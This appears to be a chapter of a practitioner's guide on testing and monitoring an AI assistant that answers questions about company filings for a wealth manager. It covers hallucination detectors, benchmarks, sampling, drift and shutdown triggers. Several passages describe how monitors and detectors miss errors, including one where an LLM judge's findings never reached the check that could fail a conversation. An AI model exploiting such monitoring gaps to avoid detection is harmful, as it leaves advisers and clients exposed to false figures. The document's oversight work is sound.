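Suppose the engineers have fixed the column problem and the assistant now answers: "Norvane's revenue was $4.12 billion in 2025, compared with $4.68 billion in 2024, a fall of 14%. Service revenue rose 6%."

The checker (a person or a program) first splits the answer into single claims that make sense on their own. For example, "A fall of 14%" becomes "Norvane's total revenue fell 14% from 2024 to 2025". A sentence that gives a cause contains at least two claims, one about the event and one about its cause.

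The checker then finds the evidence for each claim, recomputes any arithmetic and chooses a label:

| Claim | Evidence in the 2025 report | Check | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $4.12 billion in 2025 | Revenue table, 2025 column | Value, unit and year match | Supported |
| Revenue was $4.68 billion in 2024 | Revenue table, 2024 column | Value, unit and year match | Supported |
| Revenue fell 14% | Both columns | (4.68 − 4.12) ÷ 4.68 = 12% | Contradicted |
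| Service revenue rose 6% | A sentence on services | Value and direction match | Supported |

The model seems to have divided the fall of $0.56 billion by the 2025 figure instead of the 2024 figure, which gives 13.6%. Searching the report for "14%" would find nothing, so the checker has to redo the calculation.

The last step is to combine the labels. One of the four claims is wrong, so the claim-level error rate for this answer is 25%. The answer-level error rate is 100%, because the answer contains an error.

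The share of answers that contain an error (the answer-level rate) can be higher than the share of claims that are wrong (the claim-level rate). If 5% of all claims were wrong and the errors fell independently, 18.5% of four-claim answers would contain at least one error (1 − 0.95⁴), as would 40% of client notes with ten claims. A firm that wants to know how many clients will receive a false statement needs the answer-level rate.

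Errors tend to cluster in the same cases, which narrows the gap between the share of labels that are right and the share of cases that are fully right. In *Frontier Financial Judgement* (2026), AI agents judged whether news might move a share price and gave three labels to each of 82 cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 71.1% of the labels right, and all three labels right in 52.4% of cases. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all three right in only about 36% of cases.

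Neither rate accounts for how serious an error is. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), a test of AI agents on analysts' work, marks certain facts in each question as dealbreakers. An answer that gets any of them wrong scores zero. For the Norvane question, the direction of the revenue change would be an obvious dealbreaker, while an answer of 14% instead of 12% might lose only some of the marks.

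Claim-level checking also can't detect what an answer leaves out. If the assistant had written only "Service revenue rose 6%", it would have passed, so the tester also has to count how many required points the answer includes. For questions about a company's key figures, Spörer required at least 60% of the metrics in the model answer, including the headline ones such as revenue and net income.

### FinGround: different checks for different claims

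Guo and colleagues automated these steps in a system called FinGround, published in April 2026. It sorts claims into six types (numbers, dates, facts about people or companies, comparisons, regulations and calculations) and checks each type differently. For a number, it extracts the value, unit, period and company, then looks for an exact match in a table. For a calculation, it identifies the formula from a library of 47, fetches the inputs and recomputes the result, allowing a 0.5% difference for rounding. In the Norvane answer, 12% would pass and 14% would fail.

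They tested it on 1,200 answers containing 4,847 claims. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 91.4 out of 100. FActScore, a general method that also splits answers into claims but checks them all the same way, scored 76.7.

FinGround can also rewrite the claims it rejects. On FinQA, a set of calculation questions about US companies' earnings reports, 3.6% of the claims in its final answers were unsupported, compared with 18.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoning step by step. GPT-4o's rate fell to 11.3% when it received the same passages as FinGround, so part of the gain came from FinGround's better search and the rest from its checking and rewriting.

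However, fewer unsupported claims did not lead to more correct answers. Given the same passages, GPT-4o answered 75.8% of the FinQA questions correctly and FinGround 75.1%. An answer can contain only supported claims and still not answer the question, for example if it reports operating profit when the user asked for net profit.

FinGround is also weakest on wrong values close to the true one, catching only 71.4% of those within 5%. If the assistant swapped two digits and wrote $4.21 billion for Norvane's revenue, the figure would be off by about 2%, so FinGround could easily miss it. Over half of its false alarms involved hedged wording such as "approximately", and nearly a third involved figures that a company had restated.

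To estimate a model's true error rate, people need to read a sample of both flagged and unflagged claims. A firm shouldn't report the number of flagged claims as its error rate, because false alarms can outnumber real errors when most claims are correct.

### Testing a detector on planted errors

FinGround is a hallucination detector, a program that judges whether the source supports an answer. To test a detector, researchers need many answers already known to be right or wrong. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) provides a large set of these, built from SEC filings.

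*Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how Ji and colleagues built PHANTOM. They started with passages of roughly 500 tokens (a token is a little less than a word on average) from annual reports, reports of major events, fund summaries and the documents companies send out before shareholder votes. For each question about a passage, a language model wrote one faithful answer and one hallucinated answer, and human experts checked some of these sets. Ji and colleagues then added other text from real filings around the passage to bring the total to between 2,000 and 30,000 tokens, with the evidence at the beginning, in the middle or at the end.

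In PHANTOM, a detector has to decide whether an answer agrees with the evidence in a long text. Ji and colleagues found that models without special training had severe difficulty, and training open models on PHANTOM's examples helped. Detection got worse as the text grew longer, so an engineer who tests a detector on single paragraphs will probably overestimate how well it works on whole reports.

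Answer length alone is enough to detect some of PHANTOM's planted errors. Chen, Zhu and Wang compared 15,443 pairs and found that hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35. About three-quarters of the hallucinated answers had at least 55 words, and about three-quarters of the faithful ones had at most 55. A rule that flagged every answer longer than 55 words would therefore classify about three-quarters of the answers correctly without checking them against the filing.

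In November 2026, Chen, Zhu and Wang tested whether a detector detects all types of error equally well. They took 454 questions from PHANTOM and had a model write nine types of hallucination for each. A second check confirmed that 3,654 of the 4,085 usable answers were hallucinated. The detector, itself a language model, correctly judged whether answers were hallucinated 80.2% of the time, but named the right type only 44.7% of the time.

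| Type of planted error | Share the detector missed |
|---|---|
| False statement about a regulation | 5.3% |
| Wrong number | 6.8% |
| Wrong date or period | 11.1% |
| Wrong company or person | 17.6% |
| Conclusion that the source doesn't support | 26.4% |
| Faulty reasoning | 38.2% |
| General hallucination in PHANTOM's style | 46.8% |

The detector never correctly identified the remaining two types, probably because its instructions didn't list them as options. It also caught small edits more reliably than answers that differed greatly from the correct one. Someone who tested it only on altered numbers would greatly overestimate how well it detects errors.

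Chen, Zhu and Wang then rewrote the instructions so that the detector first decided whether the answer was hallucinated and only then chose a type. This raised the two scores to 95.6% and 56.1%. However, overall accuracy is a poor measure when nearly all the test answers are hallucinated. In this test 89% were, so a detector that flagged every answer would have scored 89%. That is higher than the original detector's score, even though the published figures imply that the original passed about 97% of the sound answers.

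The two-stage detector received the correct answer along with the question and the source. That is reasonable in a test before launch, where engineers have reference answers. An adviser's new question has no reference answer, so the 95.6% doesn't show how the detector would perform after launch.

### Signs of doubt in the model itself

Some answers can't be checked against a trusted document. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026) tested whether models can spot false financial statements and found that they did much better when they could compare the statement with an original. Without one, their judgments were unstable. The filings assistant has its documents, so checking answers against them should come first, but signs of the model's uncertainty may help to find answers worth a closer look.

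Researchers at the bank BNY studied two such signs that a customer can often get from a vendor's model without seeing inside it. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, asked the same question ten times in most of their tests and grouped the answers by meaning. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p), where p is each group's share of the answers

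Reviewers can estimate how uncertain a model is by asking it the same question several times and calculating the entropy of its answers. If seven answers say a company's revenue fell and three say it rose, the entropy is 0.61, using natural logarithms. If all ten agree, it is zero. Reviewers can also use the probability the model gave to each word as it wrote, which some vendors supply with the text.

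Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake the model makes every time. In the test on financial summaries, all the sampled answers had the same meaning for 99% of the questions the model got wrong. Word probabilities caught some of these cases but missed others, because a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer.

Pawar and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Across seven tests of GPT-5.4, the best method for each test scored between 0.67 and 0.81. A classifier that combined both signs did best in nearly half of all comparisons across four models. The tests had 30 to 200 questions each, too few to rank methods with similar scores.

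Wang examined the internals of three open models with 8 to 9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The study asked each model every FinQA question once and then eight more times. When all eight repeats agreed with the first answer, that answer was still wrong in 15% to 23% of cases, depending on the model, so asking the assistant again is a weak check on a calculation.

Wang then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers from one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, as the model generates text. Among these unanimous answers, the probe's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.77, while the best single signal from the model's output scored between 0.55 and 0.62. A probe trained on a network with random weights scored about 0.63 in a smaller test, so part of the probe's success may come from the wording of the questions rather than anything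 the model has learned.

The probe worked much less well on a second set of financial questions, so a firm would have to train one for its own task. A probe also needs direct access to the model's internal numbers. The wealth manager uses a vendor's model and may not get this access, but a bank that runs an open model on its own computers could try a probe.

### How accurate are current models on financial questions?

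The best 2026 models get about nine in ten simple questions right but only about half of difficult research tasks. In *FinGREAT* (October 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 92.8%, but they were classifying information from company filings, not answering questions about them. *Show Your Work* (November 2026) tested small open models on 875 questions about SEC filings, and scores ranged from 17% to 85%. Excluding the 30 questions for which the page didn't state the table's units raised most of these models' scores by one to two points.

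Samaya AI's *FrontierFinance* (2026) covers open-ended research and is unrelated to the spreadsheet benchmark of the same name. Experts wrote 220 tasks and 11,543 yes-or-no criteria for judging the answers. Samaya AI's own system ranked first.

| Test | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| *FinGREAT* | Classify information from filings | 92.8% (GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Spörer | Answer six standard questions about an annual report, given the right passages | 88.4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
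| *Show Your Work* | Answer questions about SEC filings with a small open model | 84.5% (Qwen3.5-9B) |
| Vals AI | Do an analyst's work across several filings | 57.9% with partial credit (Gemini 3.5 Flash); no model got 46% fully right |
| Samaya AI | Carry out open-ended investment research | 56.0% of criteria met (Samaya's system); 49.2% (Claude Fable 5) |

Several of these models have successors, which may well do better. Scores vary mainly because some tasks are harder than others. In Vals AI's test, the best scores were above 70% on summaries and basic calculations, but reached only 23% on financial modelling and on comparing past takeovers.

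Spörer's test is the closest to the filings assistant's task. It has 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports from around the world, on topics such as the company's total revenue, growth and cash flows. The search software split each report into passages of 1,000 tokens and gave every model the same five passages for each question.

The 88.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 leaves out the 575 questions for which those passages lacked some of the necessary information. The two Claude models in the test got 12% to 13% of those questions right. Opus 4.6 would score about 74% on all the questions. Trained people who could search the reports themselves got 82.8%, so the model beats them only if it is given the right passage. Across all twenty models, 35% of answers failed, and Spörer attributes nearly half of the failures to the search. The wealth manager might gain more from better search software than from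 a more expensive model.

Average scores also hide poor results on particular reports. Only 2 of the 20 models correctly gave the 2023 revenue growth of Bajaj Finance, an Indian lender whose report uses several fiscal-year conventions, and 6 made up a figure. Some strong models also gave the wrong revenue for Tata Consultancy Services, whose report gives amounts in crores (tens of millions). A firm that plans to add foreign filings should test each country's reports separately.

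### How many answers are enough?

If annotators check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, the firm can rule out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. If 1% of all answers were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Dividing three by the number of answers gives a good approximation for other sample sizes. The last column is based on an assumed 2,000 questions a day from the 200 advisers.

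| Answers checked, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) | Wrong answers a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 60 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

If the annotators find three errors in 300 answers, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.9%. An approval committee that wants fewer than one wrong answer in 100 can't conclude from this result that the assistant meets its limit.

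The calculation assumes that the answers are a random sample and that their errors are independent. If 300 questions cover only 30 companies, one badly scanned report could cause errors in ten answers at once, and the firm learns less from the sample than it would from 300 independent answers. Splitting each answer into four claims doesn't create 1,200 independent tests. Asking each question three times doesn't add independent tests either, though it does show how much the answers vary between runs.

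Small tests are also weak evidence that one version is better than another. On a set of 150 questions, Guo and colleagues report 67.9% correct answers for FinGround and 65.2% for GPT-4o, a difference of about four questions. Before replacing a model over such a gap, the wealth manager should run both versions on a larger set and review the questions they answer differently.

### What public tests miss

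Public benchmarks help a firm choose which models to try, but they can't replace its own test, partly because their errors are often put there on purpose. A model told to write a wrong answer may make different mistakes from one answering normally, as the long hallucinated answers in PHANTOM suggest. Engineers should therefore also test a detector on real mistakes from the assistant's trial runs.

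Models may also have seen the filings or the test questions during training. Samaya AI argues that this distorts scores on older financial benchmarks. Vals AI keeps its 450 test questions private for this reason, and Spörer kept the questions and answers off the web until publication. In Spörer's test, average accuracy fell from 77.9% to 12.0% when the search failed, which suggests that the models mostly took their answers from the passages instead of remembering them. Four of the most recently tested models still got 20% to 29% right in those cases. They may have made better use of incomplete passages, but Spörer can't rule out that some answers had leaked into their training data.

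The wealth manager can test whether the assistant takes its answers from the report or from its training data. An engineer could change Norvane's 2025 revenue from $4.12 billion to $4.37 billion in a copy of the report, adjust the totals to match, and ask the usual question. If the assistant still answers $4.12 billion, it is using its training data. Filings published after the model's training ended allow a similar check without editing.

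The reference answers can be wrong too. Spörer's checks led to corrections to 82 of them, 67 because they were incomplete and 15 because the report didn't support them. Reviewers found these errors by checking where a model's answer differed from the reference, so errors that the models shared with the reference may remain.

Vals AI publishes an example, with debatable grading, in which a model had to say whether the health insurer Centene was required to pay rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. The answer key required "no" for both years. The model wrote that the company as a whole owed none but that some of its state plans had paid them, and it lost marks. If those plans did pay rebates, the model's answer was arguably better than the key.

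Benchmark questions tend to be clearer than real ones. An adviser may misspell a company's name, ask about "last year" in January, or ask why sales rose when they actually fell. Spörer used only six question types but cites a list of 169 that analysts commonly ask. If the filings don't contain an answer, the assistant should say that it can't find one. Testers should count these refusals separately from wrong answers, because an adviser can open the report after a refusal but has no reason to after a wrong answer.

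For the filings assistant, a test before full launch might have four parts:

| Questions | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample from the 20 pilot advisers | 1,000 | The error rate in ordinary use |
| Difficult tables, restated figures and calculations | 200 | Which kinds of error remain |
| Reports with altered figures | 100 | Whether the model reads or remembers |
| Questions with no answer or a false premise | 100 | Whether the assistant declines or corrects the adviser |

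The committee should set a pass mark for each part before anyone sees the results, and the firm should report the four scores separately. If the assistant got 1% of ordinary questions wrong and 30% of questions about altered reports wrong, an average over all 1,400 questions would hide the higher error rate.

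## What should be monitored after launch?

The filings assistant's test results start to go out of date once the committee opens it to all 200 advisers. Advisers ask questions that the tests didn't cover. Companies publish new reports, so on the day Norvane Tools files its 2026 accounts, the correct answer to a question about its "revenue last year" changes. The vendor updates the model, and the firm's engineers edit the standing instructions.

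Real documents are also messier than test documents. *What We Learned Deploying GenAI for Compliance at Scale* (Gupta, 2026) describes a system that checks customer notices at a large US financial institution. Gupta, who manages data scientists at Capital One, writes that some real documents were scanned at an angle or had handwritten notes or nested tables. A model that handles 95% of documents in testing will keep receiving the difficult 5% after launch. The team had to rebuild the software that prepares documents for the model.

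Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, warns that cutting costs by shortening the text a model receives, switching to a cheaper model or reusing stored answers can make a system less accurate without triggering any alert. Vinay adds that users often notice the problem before monitoring detects it, but gives no figures for how often.

### What to log, and who acts on it

According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's November framework, a bank may set its metrics, thresholds and escalation according to a system's consequences, its autonomy, how much its output normally varies and how fast it changes. The bank has to choose the numbers, and this table shows a possible set for the filings assistant, assuming 10,000 answers a week and an approved error rate of 2%.

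| Measure | Owner | Threshold | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 300 random answers a week | Validation team | 12 wrong answers | Find the common cause and report it to the risk officer |
| Filter alerts | Compliance officer | Twice the usual number, or any alert about a confidential deal | Read the alerts and check permissions |
| Refusals | Head of engineering | Half as many again as in the pilot | Look for missing documents or an overactive filter |
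| Client complaints | Chief compliance officer | One complaint about a false statement | Search the logs for the same statement |
| Advisers' corrections to drafts | Head of the advisory business | Three corrections to one company's figures | Block drafts about that company until engineers fix the fault |
| Retrieval failures | Search engineer | 2% of questions, or a new filing missing for a day | Repair the index and rerun the affected questions |
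| Use outside the approved purpose | Head of the advisory business | 1% of questions, or any draft that recommends a trade | Block the use, or propose it for review |

The accuracy threshold of 12 wrong answers in a weekly sample of 300 allows for chance. If 2% of all answers are wrong, a sample will contain six wrong ones on average, but 12 or more in only about 2% of weeks. With a threshold of seven, the team would start an investigation in about four weeks out of ten even if nothing had changed. The higher threshold is slower to catch real problems. If the error rate doubled to 4%, a weekly sample would reach 12 only about half the time, so the team should also watch the total over four weeks.

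Checking 300 answers a week takes 40 hours, at four statements per answer and two minutes per statement. A smaller firm could check fewer answers but would take longer to notice a change.

A fall in some of these numbers can also indicate a problem. If filter alerts drop to zero, someone may have disconnected the filter. Fewer refusals may mean that the model has started to guess when the filings contain no answer.

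### Estimating the error rate with an imperfect detector

People can't check all 10,000 answers, but a hallucination detector can. To turn the share it flags into an error rate, the firm needs to know two things about the detector. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. The flagged share is therefore:

flagged share = sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)

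Solving for the error rate gives:

error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Suppose the detector flags 6% of the assistant's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The estimated error rate is 0.03 ÷ 0.77, or about 3.9%. For one week's answers, that means roughly:

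| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 312 | 78 | 390 |
| Right answers | 288 | 9,322 | 9,610 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

A dashboard that used the flagged share as the error rate would show 6%. If staff checked all 600 flagged answers and counted only the confirmed errors, they would report 3.1%. Both figures are above the approved 2%, but neither is the true error rate.

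The accuracy of the estimate depends on the figures for sensitivity and specificity, which come from answers that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those figures. (The paper counts a correct answer as the positive result, so the two terms are swapped there.) If the firm had measured its detector on 100 wrong answers and 200 right ones, this method would give a range from 0% to 6.6%, too wide to show whether the assistant is within its limit. With 2,000 right answers instead of 200, the range would be 2.7% to 5.1%.

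The right answers matter most here because so many of them are in use. A small error in the false-alarm rate, multiplied by 9,610 answers, changes the estimate a great deal. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten answers of each kind, then using the results to decide which kind to label more of.

A firm prepared to label 2,000 answers could instead estimate the error rate directly from a random sample. The validation team checks 1,200 random answers in four weeks. If 47 were wrong, the estimate would again be 3.9%, with a range of 3.0% to 5.2%. The detector may therefore add little precision when errors are rare. It's still useful because it covers every answer, including those an adviser is about to send, and can show a sudden change the day it happens.

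The correction also assumes that the detector's accuracy stays constant, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) points out in an application to scientific reviews. Earlier tests showed that a detector can catch nearly all wrong numbers but miss more than a third of reasoning errors. If advisers began to ask more questions that need reasoning, the detector's sensitivity might fall from 0.80 to 0.60. It would then flag 5.2% of answers, and the old formula would show the error rate falling to 2.9% when it was still 3.9%.

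The formula gives a negative estimate if the flagged share is below the detector's false-alarm rate, here 3%. The study of scientific reviews sets such estimates to zero, but a zero estimate doesn't prove that there are no errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. Such a detector flags wrong answers only slightly more often than right ones.

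### Looking at answers that nobody flagged

A monitoring system may report no problems because it doesn't check for them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check flagged none of 100 test conversations, though people confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. With no flags, the formula used to correct the measured error rate can't give a positive result, whatever the true rate is.

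The LLM judge in that system detected many of the problems, writing notes about suspected faults in 125 of 220 conversations. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it recorded 113 of 114 problems with order confirmation or the shopping cart under "brand voice". The check that could fail a conversation didn't use these scores, only technical failures and a few fixed rules. The study covers one product outside finance, and a program generated the conversations, so the numbers may not apply to a bank. But a bank could easily make the same mistake of not connecting the judge's findings to the check that acts on them. Engineers can test for this by putting a known false answer through the live system and checking that the right person receives an alert.

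The weekly random sample should include flagged and unflagged answers in their natural proportions, so that the team can find some of the 78 wrong answers the detector misses each week. The team can also use the sample to update its estimates of the detector's sensitivity and specificity.

Random samples often miss rare, severe errors. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers a week, and two of them report a fall in revenue as growth. A weekly random sample of 300 answers has about a 6% chance of including one, so the team would wait about 17 weeks on average to find the first. By then the assistant would have produced more than 30 such answers.

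Targeted sampling finds errors sooner. Software can compare draft notes with a database of reported revenue and select every note that describes sales as growing at a company whose revenue fell. The team can also read more answers about newly indexed filings, restated figures and foreign reports. It should report these results separately, because finding errors in 20 of 100 suspicious notes doesn't mean that 20% of all notes are wrong.

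Breeden suggests using a second language model for this work, checking messages against a list of specific statements that must be true of an acceptable message. For the filings assistant, one statement might be "the note describes revenue in the same direction as the filing". Questionable messages go to a person. Breeden argues that a vague question, such as whether a message is ethical, leaves the second model to interpret the rules and lets it repeat the first model's bias.

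### Does the same question get the same answer?

A compliance checker built by Gupta's team flagged a customer notice as non-compliant, then passed the same notice two runs later. The team came to rely on narrow questions, such as whether a letter refusing credit contains a credit score, and compared the model's answers and evidence with those of human reviewers. Gupta reports that this made the output much more reliable, but gives no figures for how often verdicts changed between runs before or after.

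In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) measured how much the outputs of five models varied from run to run on three financial tasks: answering questions about bank filings, turning questions into database queries and writing summaries for clients. The table gives the share of identical outputs at temperature zero. Temperature sets how much chance affects the choice of each word, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely one.

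| Model | Questions about filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3-8B (IBM) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Each figure comes from only 16 runs. The 12.5% represents two runs, and its 95% confidence interval is 3.5% to 36%. Even when all 16 outputs are identical, the true rate could still be about 81%. The gap between the smallest and largest models is too big to be chance, but the models differ in more than size, so the test can't show that size caused it.

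Khatchadourian and Franco nevertheless conclude that small models suit regulated work and that the 120-billion-parameter model doesn't. They work at IBM, which makes one of the two fully consistent models. Their measure also counts any change of wording as a failure, although "revenue fell 12%" and "revenue dropped 12%" mean the same thing. The rules on client communications require text to be true and balanced, not identically worded. But for numbers, Khatchadourian and Franco suggest a tolerance of 5%, which would accept $4.21 billion in place of Norvane's $4.12 billion.

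Other small models have been less consistent. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave distinct outputs in about 9% of runs at temperature zero, and GPT-4o mini in about 24%. One reason is that servers process several customers' questions together, and the size of the batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such effects hardly matter when a word's probability is close to 0 or 1, but matter much more when it is between 0.2 and 0.8. A tiny difference can then change which word the model picks, and so change the rest of the answer. Short answers have fewer points where this can happen.

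Larger models can be consistent when they decide the same case repeatedly. In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented compliance and data-handling cases. On average, about 95% of GPT-5.6 Terra's runs and about 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's gave the model's most common decision for the case. This measure compares short labels such as "escalate", so the figures can't be compared directly with those for how often a model produces identical text.

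Average scores vary even less between runs. On the finance benchmark *QuantEval* (2026), question-answering and reasoning scores had standard deviations of less than half a percentage point across three runs. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variation was between responses rather than between repeated forecasts for the same response. But a stable average doesn't protect an individual client, because the score stays the same if 50 answers change from right to wrong and 50 others change from wrong to right.

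A system can give the same wrong answer every time, so choosing the most consistent system can mean choosing a less accurate one. Khatchadourian had two automated gatekeepers decide whether to allow a banking action in 108 invented situations, three times each. One was 98.7% consistent across repeats, but only 54.5% of its decisions matched the written rule. The other was 93.1% consistent, and 82.6% of its decisions matched the rule.

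For important decisions, Khatchadourian and Franco suggest running the model several times and sending the case to a person if the answers conflict. This would have caught the Capital One manager's reversed verdict if those runs had produced conflicting answers.

### Telling drift from ordinary variation

Drift is a change over time, whereas run-to-run variation can appear within a few minutes. Khatchadourian and Franco call run-to-run variation "output drift", so a buyer should ask what a vendor's drift figure measures. To tell the two apart, the wealth manager could ask the assistant the same 50 questions ten times each, every week.

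If the model normally answers a question correctly 90% of the time and is asked it ten times a week, it will get at least seven answers right in about 99% of weeks. A fall from nine to seven is therefore weak evidence of drift, but a fall to four is strong evidence. With 50 such questions, at least one will drop below seven by chance in about half of all weeks, so the team should repeat a failed question before raising an alarm.

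The number of runs in each consistency test has to stay the same, because adding runs makes full agreement less likely even if the system hasn't changed. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) gives the example of a system that returns one label 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs will all agree in 73% of tests, but eight runs will all agree in only 43%.

The same work distinguishes between rerunning a system on live data and replaying it on frozen data. The team running the filings assistant could do both each week, using the current index for the rerun and a fixed copy of the filings for the replay. Together with the random sample, the results would help the team find the cause of a problem.

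| Fixed questions, frozen filings | Fixed questions, current filings | Random sample of real answers | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | Worse | The model, its instructions or the software around it |
| Unchanged | Worse | Worse | New documents or the search index |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Worse | Changes in what advisers ask |

The reference answers for the current filings need regular updates. Otherwise, the test will mark the assistant wrong for correctly reporting Norvane's 2026 revenue.

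### When the vendor updates the model

A contract can pin the model to a named version, but the vendor may still change the software that runs it. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a September 2025 report in which Anthropic traced random anomalies in Claude's output to a fault in the sampling software that affected only certain batch sizes. Checking only the version number wouldn't detect such a fault, so the weekly questions should continue even when the number stays the same.

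Before switching to a new version, engineers run a regression test, which checks whether questions that used to work still do. Suppose the old version answers 470 of 500 questions correctly and the new one 475. The new version may have fixed 20 answers and broken 15. Someone should read those 15, because three answers that report a fall in revenue as growth could matter more than 20 corrected rounding errors. Engineers also need to run each question several times, or they may mistake ordinary variation between runs for a regression.

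Khatchadourian recommends changing one component at a time and reusing the same cases and conditions. If the wealth manager replaced the model and rewrote the instructions on the same day, nobody could easily tell which change broke the 15 answers. The log should also keep failed attempts, because automatic retries can hide a fault when a later attempt succeeds.

After the regression test, the new version can answer real questions for a week while advisers still see only the old version's answers. The firm might then give the new version to 20 advisers and keep the old one ready in case it needs to switch back quickly. If the detector or an LLM judge changes too, the firm can't compare its scores with last month's until it has rechecked the tool against human labels.

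### Switching the assistant off

Breeden warns that owners come under extreme pressure to keep a faulty system running, especially if they have no fallback. Triggers agreed before launch make it harder to wait for one more week of data. They can have several levels:

| Level | Trigger | Who can act | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 12 wrong answers in the weekly sample | Validation team | The assistant stays on, and the team reports within two days |
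| Restrict | A false figure reaches a client | Engineer on duty | Client notes stop, and advisers can still ask questions |
| Suspend | An answer reveals a confidential deal, or a restriction fails to contain a fault | Engineer on duty or compliance officer | The whole assistant stops until the committee approves a restart |

The person on duty must be able to act without asking the head of the advisory business, whose targets may depend on the assistant.

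When the fallback is another model, Breeden recommends always giving it a small share of real tasks and monitoring it separately. Otherwise the firm may discover during an emergency that the fallback lost its connection to the filings months ago. For revenue figures, the wealth manager could keep a simple database lookup running. It could also switch off the assistant for an hour each quarter to check that advisers can work without it.

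Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework has banks consider testing their plans for detection, containment, suspension, recovery and remediation, as well as writing them down, for more consequential or autonomous uses. Switching an assistant off contains the fault, but people have already acted on its earlier answers.

### Finding and compensating affected clients

Suppose the retired teacher complains that Norvane's sales were falling when her adviser's note said they were growing. The engineer stops client notes and preserves the logs, including any due for deletion. A search finds 46 answers since launch about Norvane's revenue, 11 of which used the wrong column. Advisers used the wrong answers in seven client notes.

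The team then looks for other tables with the same layout, because the fault may affect more than one company. It reruns the relevant questions and compares the answers with the filings. Reading only the notes about Norvane could leave dozens of other clients with false information.

The firm should send all seven clients a correction that states the right figure plainly, and ask whether they acted on the note. The teacher invested $20,000. If her shares are now worth $18,400, the firm might offer to reverse the purchase at its original price, which would cost the firm $1,600. Whether it has to depends on the law and on what else the adviser told her. A client who kept her shares because of the note may also have a claim, but she won't appear in a list of recent trades.

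The incident record should contain the cause, the number of affected clients, the compensation and evidence that the repair works. Before a restart, the assistant should correctly answer the questions it got wrong and pass the full regression test, since a repair for Norvane's table could cause errors on tables with another layout. Those questions then go into the permanent test set.

According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework, internal reports may cover incidents, customer remediation, significant changes and exceptions to controls. Laws, regulations and contracts may also require the firm to notify outside parties, by deadlines that depend on the type of incident. A rule that took effect in 2022 gives US banks 36 hours to tell their federal regulator about a serious computer-security incident. A cyberattack that disrupted the bank's main services could count, but a wrong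 revenue figure normally wouldn't. The firm's incident plan should therefore list the possible recipients and deadlines, and name the lawyer who decides which apply.

### When the system can act as well as write

An AI agent might look up a customer, change an address or start a payment. Monitoring should cover these actions as well as the agent's final message, because two runs can end with the same message after doing different things.

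In Khatchadourian's study of older agents, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented data problems three times each. The recorded decision was the same in all three runs for 84% of the problems, but the sequence of tools was the same for only 26%. In one problem, where a trade had a negative price, all three runs ended with the label "quarantine", but only the first called the tool that alerts a person. Some of the agreement may be artificial, because the recording software filled in "quarantine" whenever it couldn't read a decision.

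In *DFAH-Bench*, the newer models GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 also usually repeated their decisions, but they repeated the full sequence of tools, inputs and results only 52% and 45% of the time. Many of these differences may be harmless, such as a reworded reason for escalating a case, but others change the evidence retrieved. In three runs of one case, Sonnet 5 searched for earlier fixes with slightly different terms and found a relevant record in two runs but nothing in the other.

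An agent's log should include each tool call with its inputs and results, and the final decision, but the log may be incomplete. Khatchadourian took records of 48 runs and deleted the same calls from each repeat of a case, and the repeats still agreed perfectly. A check for required tools detected the missing calls in 24 runs, while a comparison with a second record, made as each tool finished, detected them in all 48. A bank can make a similar comparison between the agent's log and the payment system's own ledger.

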